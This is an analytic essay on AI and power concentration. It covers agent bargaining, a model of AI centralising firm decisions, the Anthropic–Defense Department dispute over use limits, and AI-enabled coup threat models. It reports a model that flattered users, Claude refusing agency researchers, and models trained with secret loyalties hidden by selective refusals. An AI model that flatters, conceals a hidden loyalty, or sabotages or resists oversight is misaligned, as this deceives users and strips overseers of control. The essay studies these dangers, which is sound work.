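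Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The appeals court's point about customers might not protect Perplexity from such a claim. By 1 December the judge had narrowed the lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

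Even if Perplexity wins, Amazon can try to block agents by technical means or enforce its terms against customers. Unless a law requires Amazon to admit outside agents, its customers can't count on being able to choose their own.

Kapoor and colleagues warn about platform companies such as Meta, but an outside company's agent isn't necessarily loyal to its users either. Perplexity's users sued it in November 2026. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* reports their allegation that Comet sent the company the full address of every page they visited, even after they had switched off access to their browsing history. Open access would let more companies compete for customers, but it wouldn't make any of their agents act in customers' interests.

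### A stronger agent on the other side

Some defenders of the gradual disempowerment thesis expect individuals to lose power even if every platform has to admit outside agents and everyone has a perfectly loyal one. They argue that companies and states will have agents too, and can afford better ones.

In a hypothetical insurance claim, a driver would accept 4,000 for a damaged car, and the insurer would pay up to 6,000 to avoid going to court. Two equally good agents might settle on 5,000. If the insurer's agent is better, they might settle on 4,500. Over a million claims, that difference would move 500 million from drivers to insurers, though few drivers would think 500 was worth disputing.

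Even apart from money, AI agents may help companies more than individuals. Companies now rely on human thinking, just as their customers do, and lose a lot of information between departments. AI could remove much of that disadvantage, because many copies of an agent can share information and work towards one goal. A person has no departments to coordinate, so may gain less. A system that acts for a company may also be easier to build than one that captures everything a particular person cares about.

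Individuals would struggle to match this even with agents as good as the insurer's. A million drivers want different things, so their agents would have to negotiate with one another before they could act together. The objectors accept that personal agents would help somewhat, but they think people also need a state committed to keeping them powerful.

One reply is that the two sides are already unequal. The insurer has lawyers, trained negotiators and records of past claims, while the driver may have one free evening and a confusing policy document. If the driver would have settled for 4,300 alone, getting 4,500 through an agent is an improvement, even though the insurer has the better agent. A driver who could have negotiated 5,000 alone would be worse off. So whether personal agents strengthen people depends partly on how well those people would negotiate alone.

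A stronger agent may also have a smaller advantage when offers are easy to compare. In the restaurant market, two small open-weight models did almost as well as the commercial models when they received the three best matches, but they fell further behind when they had to search. Better search tools and standard contracts might narrow the gap between a cheap agent and an expensive one. This evidence is limited because choosing a restaurant is much simpler than disputing an insurance claim. The agents in the freight and mock-shop experiments only picked from lists, so those results don't measure how much a stronger agent would gain by bargaining.

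The best reply combines personal agents with rules about how they deal with one another. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that agents could do some of the organising that often stops people from acting together. They also suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents of equal ability. An insurer could simply refuse one driver who insisted on this. A million drivers acting together might succeed, or a regulator could make equal agents a condition of selling insurance. But this concedes much of the objection, because a driver can switch agents alone but needs other people, or a government, to change the terms on which the agent bargains.

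## Companies that move decisions from local managers to headquarters

The insurer in that example can set its agent's bargaining policy once and apply it to a million claims. Without the agent, it would probably need hundreds of claims handlers, each with some discretion over what to offer. Most of that discretion now moves to the insurer's head office, so power gathers in the company that deploys the agent. The developer of the underlying model still has power over the insurer.

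Companies have long had a good reason not to centralise too much, because people at the top don't know enough about what is happening lower down. The economist Friedrich Hayek based a famous argument against planned economies on this problem, which AI may be reducing.

### Knowledge that headquarters doesn't have

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against economists who thought a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy. He granted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but said that many economic decisions depend on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", which is scattered among millions of people. His examples include a shipper who earns a living by filling half-empty steamers.

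The shipper can't simply report this knowledge to the planners. Planners work from statistics, which have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. The facts also change from day to day. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

Someone making decisions locally also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices provide that information. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers use less of it, though most of them never learn why. Hayek's alternative to central planning was to let prices coordinate local decisions without a central authority.

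Hayek was writing about whole economies, but a company with many branches has a smaller version of the same problem. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI eases this problem in two ways. It can learn from sales records, transcripts and sensor data what experienced workers do but can't easily explain, so the company can copy and move that local knowledge. It also lets headquarters process far more of this information. A shopkeeper may know that one customer loves peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now find such preferences in data from its tills.

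Lee's *AI agents need middle managers too* describes a system at 01.AI, the AI company he runs. His staff call it "Kai-Fu's Boss AI", and it connects to all the company's records and communications. It once found two teams that had spent three months building the same feature without anyone noticing.

### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model has two local managers, who might run cafés, and a headquarters. Contracts can't cover everything that might happen, so the three bargain over the proceeds after the work is done. How much effort they make beforehand depends on what they expect from the bargaining. A manager who owns her café can keep running it if the talks fail, which gives her more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. A headquarters that owns both cafés can coordinate them.

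Two quantities determine which arrangement is better. The gain from coordination, *λ*, is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs the cafés together. Local autonomy, *α*, is what a manager can achieve alone, as a fraction of what the same effort would add if she worked with headquarters on her own café.

Suppose that an extra hour of a manager's effort adds 60 when she works with headquarters on her café, and that she could achieve half of that alone (*α* = 0.5). The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which they might join. With two managers, this rule gives her a sixth of what her effort adds when she works with headquarters and half of what it adds when she works alone. (She also gets a third of what it adds when all three work together, but that part is the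 same whoever owns the cafés.)

If she owns her café, the hour earns her 10 from working with headquarters and 15 from being able to work alone, a total of 25. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can earn nothing alone, but coordination multiplies the first part by *λ*:

| | Headquarters owns both cafés | Each manager owns her café |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters can acquire her knowledge, *λ* = 2 | 20 | 25 |
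| Headquarters can acquire her knowledge, *λ* = 3 | 30 | 25 |
| Her knowledge can't leave her, any *λ* | 10 | 25 |

When *λ* exceeds 2.5, central ownership gives the local manager a stronger incentive to invest than local ownership does. Central ownership always strengthens headquarters' incentive to invest, so above 2.5 the company as a whole does better with it.

The last row is Hayek's case. Headquarters can own both buildings, but the second café is useless to it without the second manager's knowledge. So headquarters has nothing to coordinate when it works with only one manager, and *λ* drops out. Headquarters' incentive is then the same under either arrangement, but the manager's is stronger if she owns her café. Local ownership is therefore better, however large the gain from coordination would be.

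The general version has *N* managers and a headquarters that can process only *K* of their *N* assets, such as cafés. If headquarters can acquire the managers' knowledge and the managers are alike, centralisation yields more whenever

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten cafés, *λ* must exceed these values:

| Cafés headquarters can process | *α* = 0 | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
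| 2 | 5.00 | 8.06 | 11.11 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 3.22 | 4.44 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 2.22 |

In the middle column, if headquarters can process only two cafés, centralisation wins when coordination makes effort about eight times as valuable. If it can process all ten, a gain of 61% is enough, even though the managers are no worse at their jobs. These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary, so centralisation may also win below them.

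The threshold in the top row is so high partly because the model assumes that headquarters and a manager together earn nothing from a café that headquarters owns but can't process. If such a café earned what it would without coordination, the threshold would fall from 8.06 to about 4.06. A real company could also centralise two cafés and leave the other eight alone.

A more serious limitation is that managers in the model can't cooperate with each other unless headquarters takes part. This rules out the kind of coordination Hayek had in mind, in which people adjust to one another through prices. The model can therefore show when headquarters should take over from managers who have no other way to coordinate, but not that central planning beats a market.

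### Cookies, supermarkets and factories

In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system and used it to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and head-office managers came to decide which items each store would stock and how many.

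Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer these cases as early evidence, along with figures on American retail. Shops that weren't part of a chain accounted for about half of retail sales and employment in 1977 and a third in 2007. The four largest firms' share of the retail market rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today.

Most of this happened before today's AI existed, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recognise. The market share figures don't directly measure who makes decisions, since a chain can grow while its store managers keep choosing the stock. Chains may also have grown for reasons that have little to do with computers, such as cheaper bulk purchasing. The histories of individual companies are better evidence of who decides, but there are only two of them.

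*Predictive analytics and centralization of authority* (Labro, Lang and Omartian, 2023) comes closer to testing the theory, using census data on more than 25,000 American factories in 2010 and 2015. Predictive analytics is software that forecasts things like demand and defects from past data. Factories that used more of it delegated fewer decisions to local managers and spent less on managers' pay. The Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor* adds that head offices took more control of hiring, promotion, pay, pricing and the choice of products. Companies also became more likely to fire or reassign managers who missed their targets.

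Companies that already wanted tighter control might have bought more analytics, which would produce the same pattern. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the results held up in a test based on increased government demand for data. That is some evidence against this explanation, because the demand came from outside the companies.

Some technology has left more decisions to local managers. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues studied firms in the United States and seven European countries in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*. Software that gave plant managers better information was associated with more autonomy for them, as was design software for production workers. Data networks were associated with less autonomy for both groups. This is probably because better information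 helps managers solve problems on the spot, while better connections make it easier to pass problems to head office.

A branch manager can use an AI model to answer questions, and head office can use the same model to summarize every branch. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a framework for designing workplaces, therefore proposes checking whether a company sends the AI's output to the worker or to a supervisor, and whether workers may act on it without asking permission. Giving everyone expert knowledge flattens a hierarchy only if they also get the authority to decide.

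### Does AI enlarge companies or help small ones?

Large companies have been quicker to buy AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) matched accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, to financial data on American public companies. The median company with an account had 2,934 workers, compared with 424 for those without one. Even within the same industry, companies in the top 5% by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt it.

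But these companies were already large when they adopted ChatGPT, so the comparison can't show that AI made them grow. It also leaves out private companies, and some of the non-adopters may use another developer's models. Among the adopters, larger companies used ChatGPT less per employee. OpenAI employed or paid all the researchers, though this result isn't obviously favorable to the company.

Employees across the companies' ranks used ChatGPT. Managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly users at the average company, and executives about 10%. Early-career workers were a smaller group but sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at their company. So use isn't limited to head offices, but drafting a report with ChatGPT doesn't give a trainee more say over what happens to the report.

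New companies look different. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared American start-ups built around AI with others in the same industry that started at about the same time. The AI start-ups were 25% smaller and had a share of managers about 15% lower, but investors valued them about the same. Research described by UNC Kenan-Flagler (2026) found that venture capitalists were backing more companies with smaller sums. Elena Simintzi, one of the researchers, summarized the findings as more firms but not more jobs.

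This is evidence that AI can help small companies, though perhaps not ones that anybody could start. Start-ups with venture capital are very different from cafés, and The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that the start-ups in Kim and Koning's study tend to hire senior people from elite universities, many of them in Silicon Valley.

Minfin's *Компанії стали частіше скорочувати керівників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a Korn Ferry survey in which 42% of companies had cut management posts within two years. When a company removes a layer of managers, their decisions can move down to teams, up to executives or into software, so the cuts don't necessarily give everyone else more freedom. The survey figure doesn't distinguish between these three outcomes.

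The payments company Block hopes to move many of its managers' decisions into software. *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay published by Sequoia and written by Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, with Roelof Botha, says that Block intends to "replace what the hierarchy does". Munis (2026) reported in Fortune that the essay appeared weeks after Dorsey had cut the staff by 40%. According to People Matters, Block is in the early stages of having AI systems coordinate work, track projects and assign tasks. If executives set the goals and understand how the system pursues them, this concentrates power at the top of Block. If nobody there can say why the system gave a project to one team and not another, that decision has left human hands.

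Such plans have failed before. Lee recalls that Google tried to do without managers in the early 2000s and brought them back within a few months, after its co-founder Larry Page was overwhelmed by expense reports and staff disputes. An AI system could process the expense reports but perhaps could not resolve the disputes.

Neither Chatterji and colleagues nor Kim and Koning measured who has the authority to decide what. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave the question of whether adopting AI predicts centralisation within companies to future research. Until someone tests this for AI agents, as Labro and colleagues did for predictive analytics, the case that AI centralises decisions rests mostly on the model and on evidence from older technology.

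### When the knowledge moves the other way

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the economist Avi Goldfarb questions an assumption behind the model. He points out that headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to explain. In a franchise, headquarters knows about marketing and supply chains, while a manual already sets out much of what happens in each restaurant. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge available to everyone, a restaurant owner can forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain.

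Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow this way, but they still expect centralisation where the gains from coordination are large. Goldfarb replies that coordination doesn't require central decisions. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify handle payments and logistics for millions of small sellers, who still choose what to sell. These platforms can have a lot of power themselves, as the experiments with shopping agents showed, but a seller on Shopify decides more than a store manager at Walmart.

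Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see a billion-dollar company with one employee as an extreme case of centralisation, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally be radical decentralisation. The answer depends on how many such companies there are. If one replaces a firm of 1,000 people, a single person makes the decisions that many used to share, but if all 1,000 can start their own companies, more people make decisions than before, although they may all depend on the same few AI developers.

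### What could keep decisions local

Some knowledge may be hard to copy. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study of managers who could override a model's advice on which parts to stock. They were more likely to override it for new products and when demand was volatile, and their overrides improved decisions when demand was volatile. This fits Hayek's view that local knowledge matters most when things change. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect people to keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, but they think this advantage will shrink as AI improves.

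Central control may also erode the knowledge it depends on. An AI system can copy what a café manager knows about her neighbourhood today, but the neighbourhood will change, and a manager who only carries out instructions has little reason to keep learning about it. In a few years, the company's data might no longer contain anyone's good judgment. The Stone Center summarises a model in which shared knowledge is lost in a similar way on a larger scale. *From Automation to Augmentation* cites a related result that an employer may prefer not to delegate to a more accurate AI, because its workers would then put less effort into judging well.

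Delay is another reason to decide locally. A rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, and a trading program that waits for a distant computer may miss the trade. But the local decision-maker in these cases is a machine, so local managers don't regain any power. If headquarters writes the policy that every local machine follows, control is as central as before. If the machines have wide discretion, no person makes the decisions, either locally or at headquarters.

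Law and people's preferences do more to protect human decisions, because they can apply even where a machine would decide better. People may want a human judge to pass sentence, and licensing rules may require a human pilot or doctor. But rules that require human oversight don't always specify which human. A bank could replace the judgment of 500 branch managers with one model and a small review team at head office and still have a human in charge. To keep decisions local, a law would have to specify who must make them, as licensing rules often do.

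A head office that regrets centralising can quickly return authority to its local managers, but restoring their experience takes longer. It also may not want to reverse the change. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) proposes that centralisation reinforces itself as a company accumulates data, and that managers' own incentives help to sustain it, though this is still a hypothesis. Local managers can't reverse the change themselves, but they can leave, and according to Goldfarb, AI may make it easier for them to start their own businesses.

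### From economic to political power

A store manager who loses control of the cookie schedule has lost some freedom at work, but the town has not lost any self-government. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest three ways in which economic centralisation could become political:

- Large companies have more money and more reason to lobby. They cite research finding that American policy follows the wishes of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens.
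- Companies that control search, summaries and news feeds can influence public debate.
- If AI reduces the reward for education, people may learn less and take less part in politics.

The first route depends on the size and wealth of companies, not on whether headquarters or local managers make the decisions. Walmart would have much the same lobbying budget if its store managers ordered their own stock. So the political argument holds only if AI makes companies larger or markets more concentrated, and the recent evidence for that is weak. The second route applies to a few companies, several of which also develop AI, and not to most deployers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe the third as an open question. Goldfarb doubts that a model of the firm can support conclusions about economic systems, and notes that the same reasoning, in reverse, could predict a new era of "entrepreneurial democratic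 capitalism".

Companies can also gain power more directly than by lobbying. By Lazar's standard, companies govern when they set the working rules of a local labour market. Labro and colleagues found head offices taking over decisions about hiring and pay. If a few chains employ much of a town and each sets pay by a national formula, people the residents have never met decide what many of them earn. Residents hadn't elected the local managers either, but they could argue with them, and the managers had some power to respond.

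Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that the political danger depends less on centralisation than on whether anyone can hold the centre to account. Centralisation can help, since a legislature can regulate one national pay formula more easily than the pay decisions of 5,000 store managers. But a company large enough to have such a formula is also better able to fight the regulation.

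## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over limits on use

A government can regulate a company, but it can also be its customer and punish it for refusing to sell on the government's terms. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to let it use Claude for anything lawful. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain. They have been in court since March over a question that affects every developer, which is whether the company that trains a model or the state that deploys it decides what the model may do.

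### What the department demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out facts that neither side disputes. The Department of Defense cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, under looser terms than ordinary customers get. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

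In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He told the department that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, he worried that AI makes it possible to monitor people in ways lawmakers never considered, so a programme could be legal and still collect more about Americans than anyone intended. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

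Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and from anyone affiliated with the department. The department might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

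Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer then gave staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

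The armed forces kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts, which reached opposite results:

| | Title 10 of the US Code, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
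|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2–1 |
| Position afterwards | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The department may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum, written after it had taken two of them. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

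The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had shown no bad motive, but held that the second law doesn't require one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* traces the difference between the rulings to the words "adversary" and "any person". The judges also found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

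No one still argued that Anthropic could access Claude Gov after delivery. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the appeals court upheld the designation because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send out updates. Training does give a developer power over every customer, as the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users showed. But every developer trains its models, so the department could probably use this reasoning to exclude any of them.

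Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the court also relied on. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The judges thought the department could reasonably fear that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

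The evidence behind that fear is thin. The first incident appears to have happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The second conflicts with Amodei's public statement that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

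Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. The full court seems not to have ruled by early December.

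Meanwhile, both rulings stand. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but it can't enforce the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. On 20 November Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, said the department did not use Claude for "war activities". Anthropic had gone public the day before at a value of almost $2 trillion, so losing this customer has not ruined it, but a small supplier might have gone out of business before the first ruling.

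### The case for each side

The department's supporters argue that voters choose a president and a Congress to decide what the armed forces may do, and that a company shouldn't add prohibitions of its own. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objects that Lin's ruling overlooks the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Michael makes the more practical argument that many defence contractors develop weapons and can't rely on a model whose terms forbid that.

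Even people who share Anthropic's worries have reason to take this argument seriously. Nobody elected Amodei, and another company could use the same power to forbid something the public wants, such as defending an ally.

Anthropic accepts that the government makes military decisions, but claims the right to refuse to supply its product for uses it believes are unsafe. It knows more than its customers about how Claude fails, and the department can buy a different model. On this view, Anthropic's refusal overrides no one as long as the government is free to go elsewhere and the company is free to say no. The sanctions threatened the company's freedom to say no, because most companies will accept a contract term if the government can cut them off from thousands of private customers for refusing it.

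The two sides may have disagreed less about the uses than about who should decide on them. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, Anthropic's limits would have prevented little that the department wanted to do. But the department would be the first to decide what counts as lawful, often in secret, and a court might never review its interpretation.

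At the February meeting, Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Yet OpenAI now publishes similar limits. Its contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two companies' limits may still differ in important details, such as who decides whether a use breaks them. OpenAI says its role is to help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

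The strongest complaint against each side is that Congress never voted on its terms. Anthropic wrote its own, and the "any lawful use" clause came from a cabinet secretary. A law on surveillance and autonomous weapons would answer that complaint by binding the department regardless of supplier, and Anthropic would no longer need to write its own rule.

Officers and officials still decide how to carry out surveillance or use a weapon, under whatever law applies, as they did before AI. The appeals court has confirmed that the department can exclude a supplier that wants a say in those decisions. The department or a later president could lift the exclusion at any time. If the military handed more of the work to AI and lost the people who used to do it, that change would be harder to undo.

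### The argument from many hands

A more general reason to want AI systems that can refuse a government is that seizing or abusing power has always required the help of many people. Soldiers have to hold the streets, police arrest opponents and clerks process the orders, and any of them can refuse, delay or warn somebody. The Soviet hardliners who tried to take over in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that obey whoever controls them could do much of this work, so people plotting to take power would have far fewer others to persuade.

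Anthropic makes this argument in its constitution for Claude and asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands". 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes the military version of the danger, in which a leader makes the armed forces' AI personally loyal. In the RAND model's terms, a coup used to need a large coalition, but obedient AI lets a much smaller one succeed.

Human refusal has never been a reliable check. Soldiers and officials have helped with many successful coups, and some have refused lawful orders from governments they disliked. But the decision to obey or refuse was spread across many people. Replacing them with an AI model concentrates that decision, even if the model is as likely to refuse as they are.

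Suppose that a coup needs at least 80 of an army's 100 units to obey, and each unit has a 70% chance of obeying. If the units decide independently, the coup has less than a 2% chance of success. Now replace the units with copies of one model that also has a 70% chance of obeying. Every copy gives the same answer, so the coup succeeds 70% of the time. (Real soldiers watch one another, so the figure for people should be well above 2%.)

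The uniformity can also make the country safer than it was with human soldiers. If the model has only a 1% chance of obeying an order to carry out a coup, the coup almost always fails. But if the same model mistakes a lawful defence for a coup, every unit stops at once, the kind of failure the department says it fears. Safety therefore depends on how one model was trained and who can retrain it.

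### Rules that tell a model to refuse

Anthropic's constitution contains an absolute rule that Claude must never help any person or group to seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the economy or the armed forces. The rule applies to Anthropic as well. For less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to judge whether power is legitimate by asking, among other things:

- whether people are gaining it by methods widely seen as fair, such as winning elections, or by fraud and coercion
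- whether courts, a free press or other institutions can still hold them to account
- whether they are acting openly or relying on secrecy

If Claude is persuaded that helping someone gain outsized power would be good, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it.

In its Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models, OpenAI commits to keeping humanity in control of how AI is used and shaped. It prohibits using its models for mass surveillance, undermining human autonomy or eroding participation in civic life. OpenAI gives its models less guidance than Anthropic does on how to recognise an illegitimate attempt to gain power.

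These rules may not apply where they matter most. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Claude Gov has some of the commercial Claude's safeguards, but the ban on surveillance and autonomous warfare was only a contract term. Judge Lin noted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the department used the model. The ban therefore depended on the department keeping its promise, and Anthropic might never have learned of a breach.

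### Who controls the refusal?

Even if a model reliably refuses, most of the check that thousands of soldiers once shared passes to the people who write the model's rule and train it to follow that rule. Claude's duty to refuse Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic keeps training Claude to have it. Staff at the company could object if their managers tried to remove the rule, so some people could still act as a check, though far fewer than in an army. Employees of AI companies do sometimes take a stand. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed in their personal capacities.

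Alternatively, the developer could leave more of the judgment to the model. That would reduce the developer's control over each decision, but it would also move power out of human hands, since an AI system would be deciding which human orders are legitimate. The model might also decide badly, because on a classified network it would get most of its information from its operators, and a general planning a coup could describe the coup as a lawful emergency measure. A soldier given the same orders could look around and talk to other soldiers, and could later be tried for obeying.

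Anthropic tries to limit this danger by asking Claude to act as a conscientious objector. Claude may openly decline to help, but it shouldn't sabotage the work, deceive the people overseeing it or resist being shut down, so it can veto only its own participation.

That veto provides little protection if the person giving the orders can use another model. When the customer is the one that needs checking, competition helps it find a supplier that won't refuse, whereas in most markets competition protects customers from a developer that abuses its position. A government would need only one willing developer, or an open-weight model and engineers who can train the refusals out of it.

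*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Davidson and colleagues, recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If the plotters in the example needed three models to cooperate, and each independently had a 70% chance of obeying, their chance of success would fall from 70% to 34%. This drop would be smaller if the models had similar dispositions, as models from competing developers often do, and it would disappear if the government could replace any model that refused. A rule requiring several providers would therefore work as a check only if it also stopped the government from dropping a supplier for refusing an unlawful order.

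### Asking the public

If a few companies write these rules, they could at least ask other people what the rules should be. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained one experimental model on the public's principles and another on its own. The first model showed less social bias in a standard test and did about as well in mathematics and language.

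The exercise had a much smaller effect on the Claude that people use. Anthropic included a principle about disability rights from the exercise when it trained Claude 3. In 2025 OpenAI also asked more than 1,000 people from several countries how its models should behave. They mostly agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec, and the company revised some passages where they didn't.

*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, an article in Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, dismisses such exercises as little more than market research because the companies decide whether and how to use the answers. It also objects that the exercises ask people how to adjust the technology and never whether to build it. The first criticism is hard to answer. A sample of 1,000 people can show fairly accurately what the public thinks, but Lazar's standard requires those who govern to have authorisation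 from the governed, and a survey doesn't give it. The participants also couldn't have stopped either company from ignoring them.

Amodei has suggested that representative governments might one day contribute to Claude's constitution, though he wouldn't do this yet because legislatures are so slow. In September 2026 he told CBS that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, and that he would prefer some form of joint oversight by several democracies, which he thought would take years to arrange.

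### Could a company overpower its own government?

Davidson and colleagues think that the people most likely to stage a coup with AI are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that it could happen even in established democracies. They describe three main ways in which AI makes a coup easier:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them.
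- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems during training, so that government departments adopt them without knowing whom they really serve.
- A few people could keep the best systems for themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons development.

The first is the many-hands problem. The second is the danger that a model could refuse illegitimate orders from everyone except one person, and its refusals could hide that loyalty. Davidson and colleagues want developers to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to their best models with several other parties.

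The more recent *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century, and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The article, written under a pseudonym, was published by the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation behind the coup report.

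Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the author thinks the company's own government could notice its growing power and step in.

The Anthropic dispute partly supports this. Within eight days of Amodei's refusal, the government had ordered its agencies to drop the company, barred contractors from dealing with it and begun removing its products. It had also threatened to use the law to take what it wanted. In April, the appeals court refused Anthropic's request to pause the sanctions, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The dispute was over two restrictions in a contract, so a government that feared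 a coup would presumably go much further.

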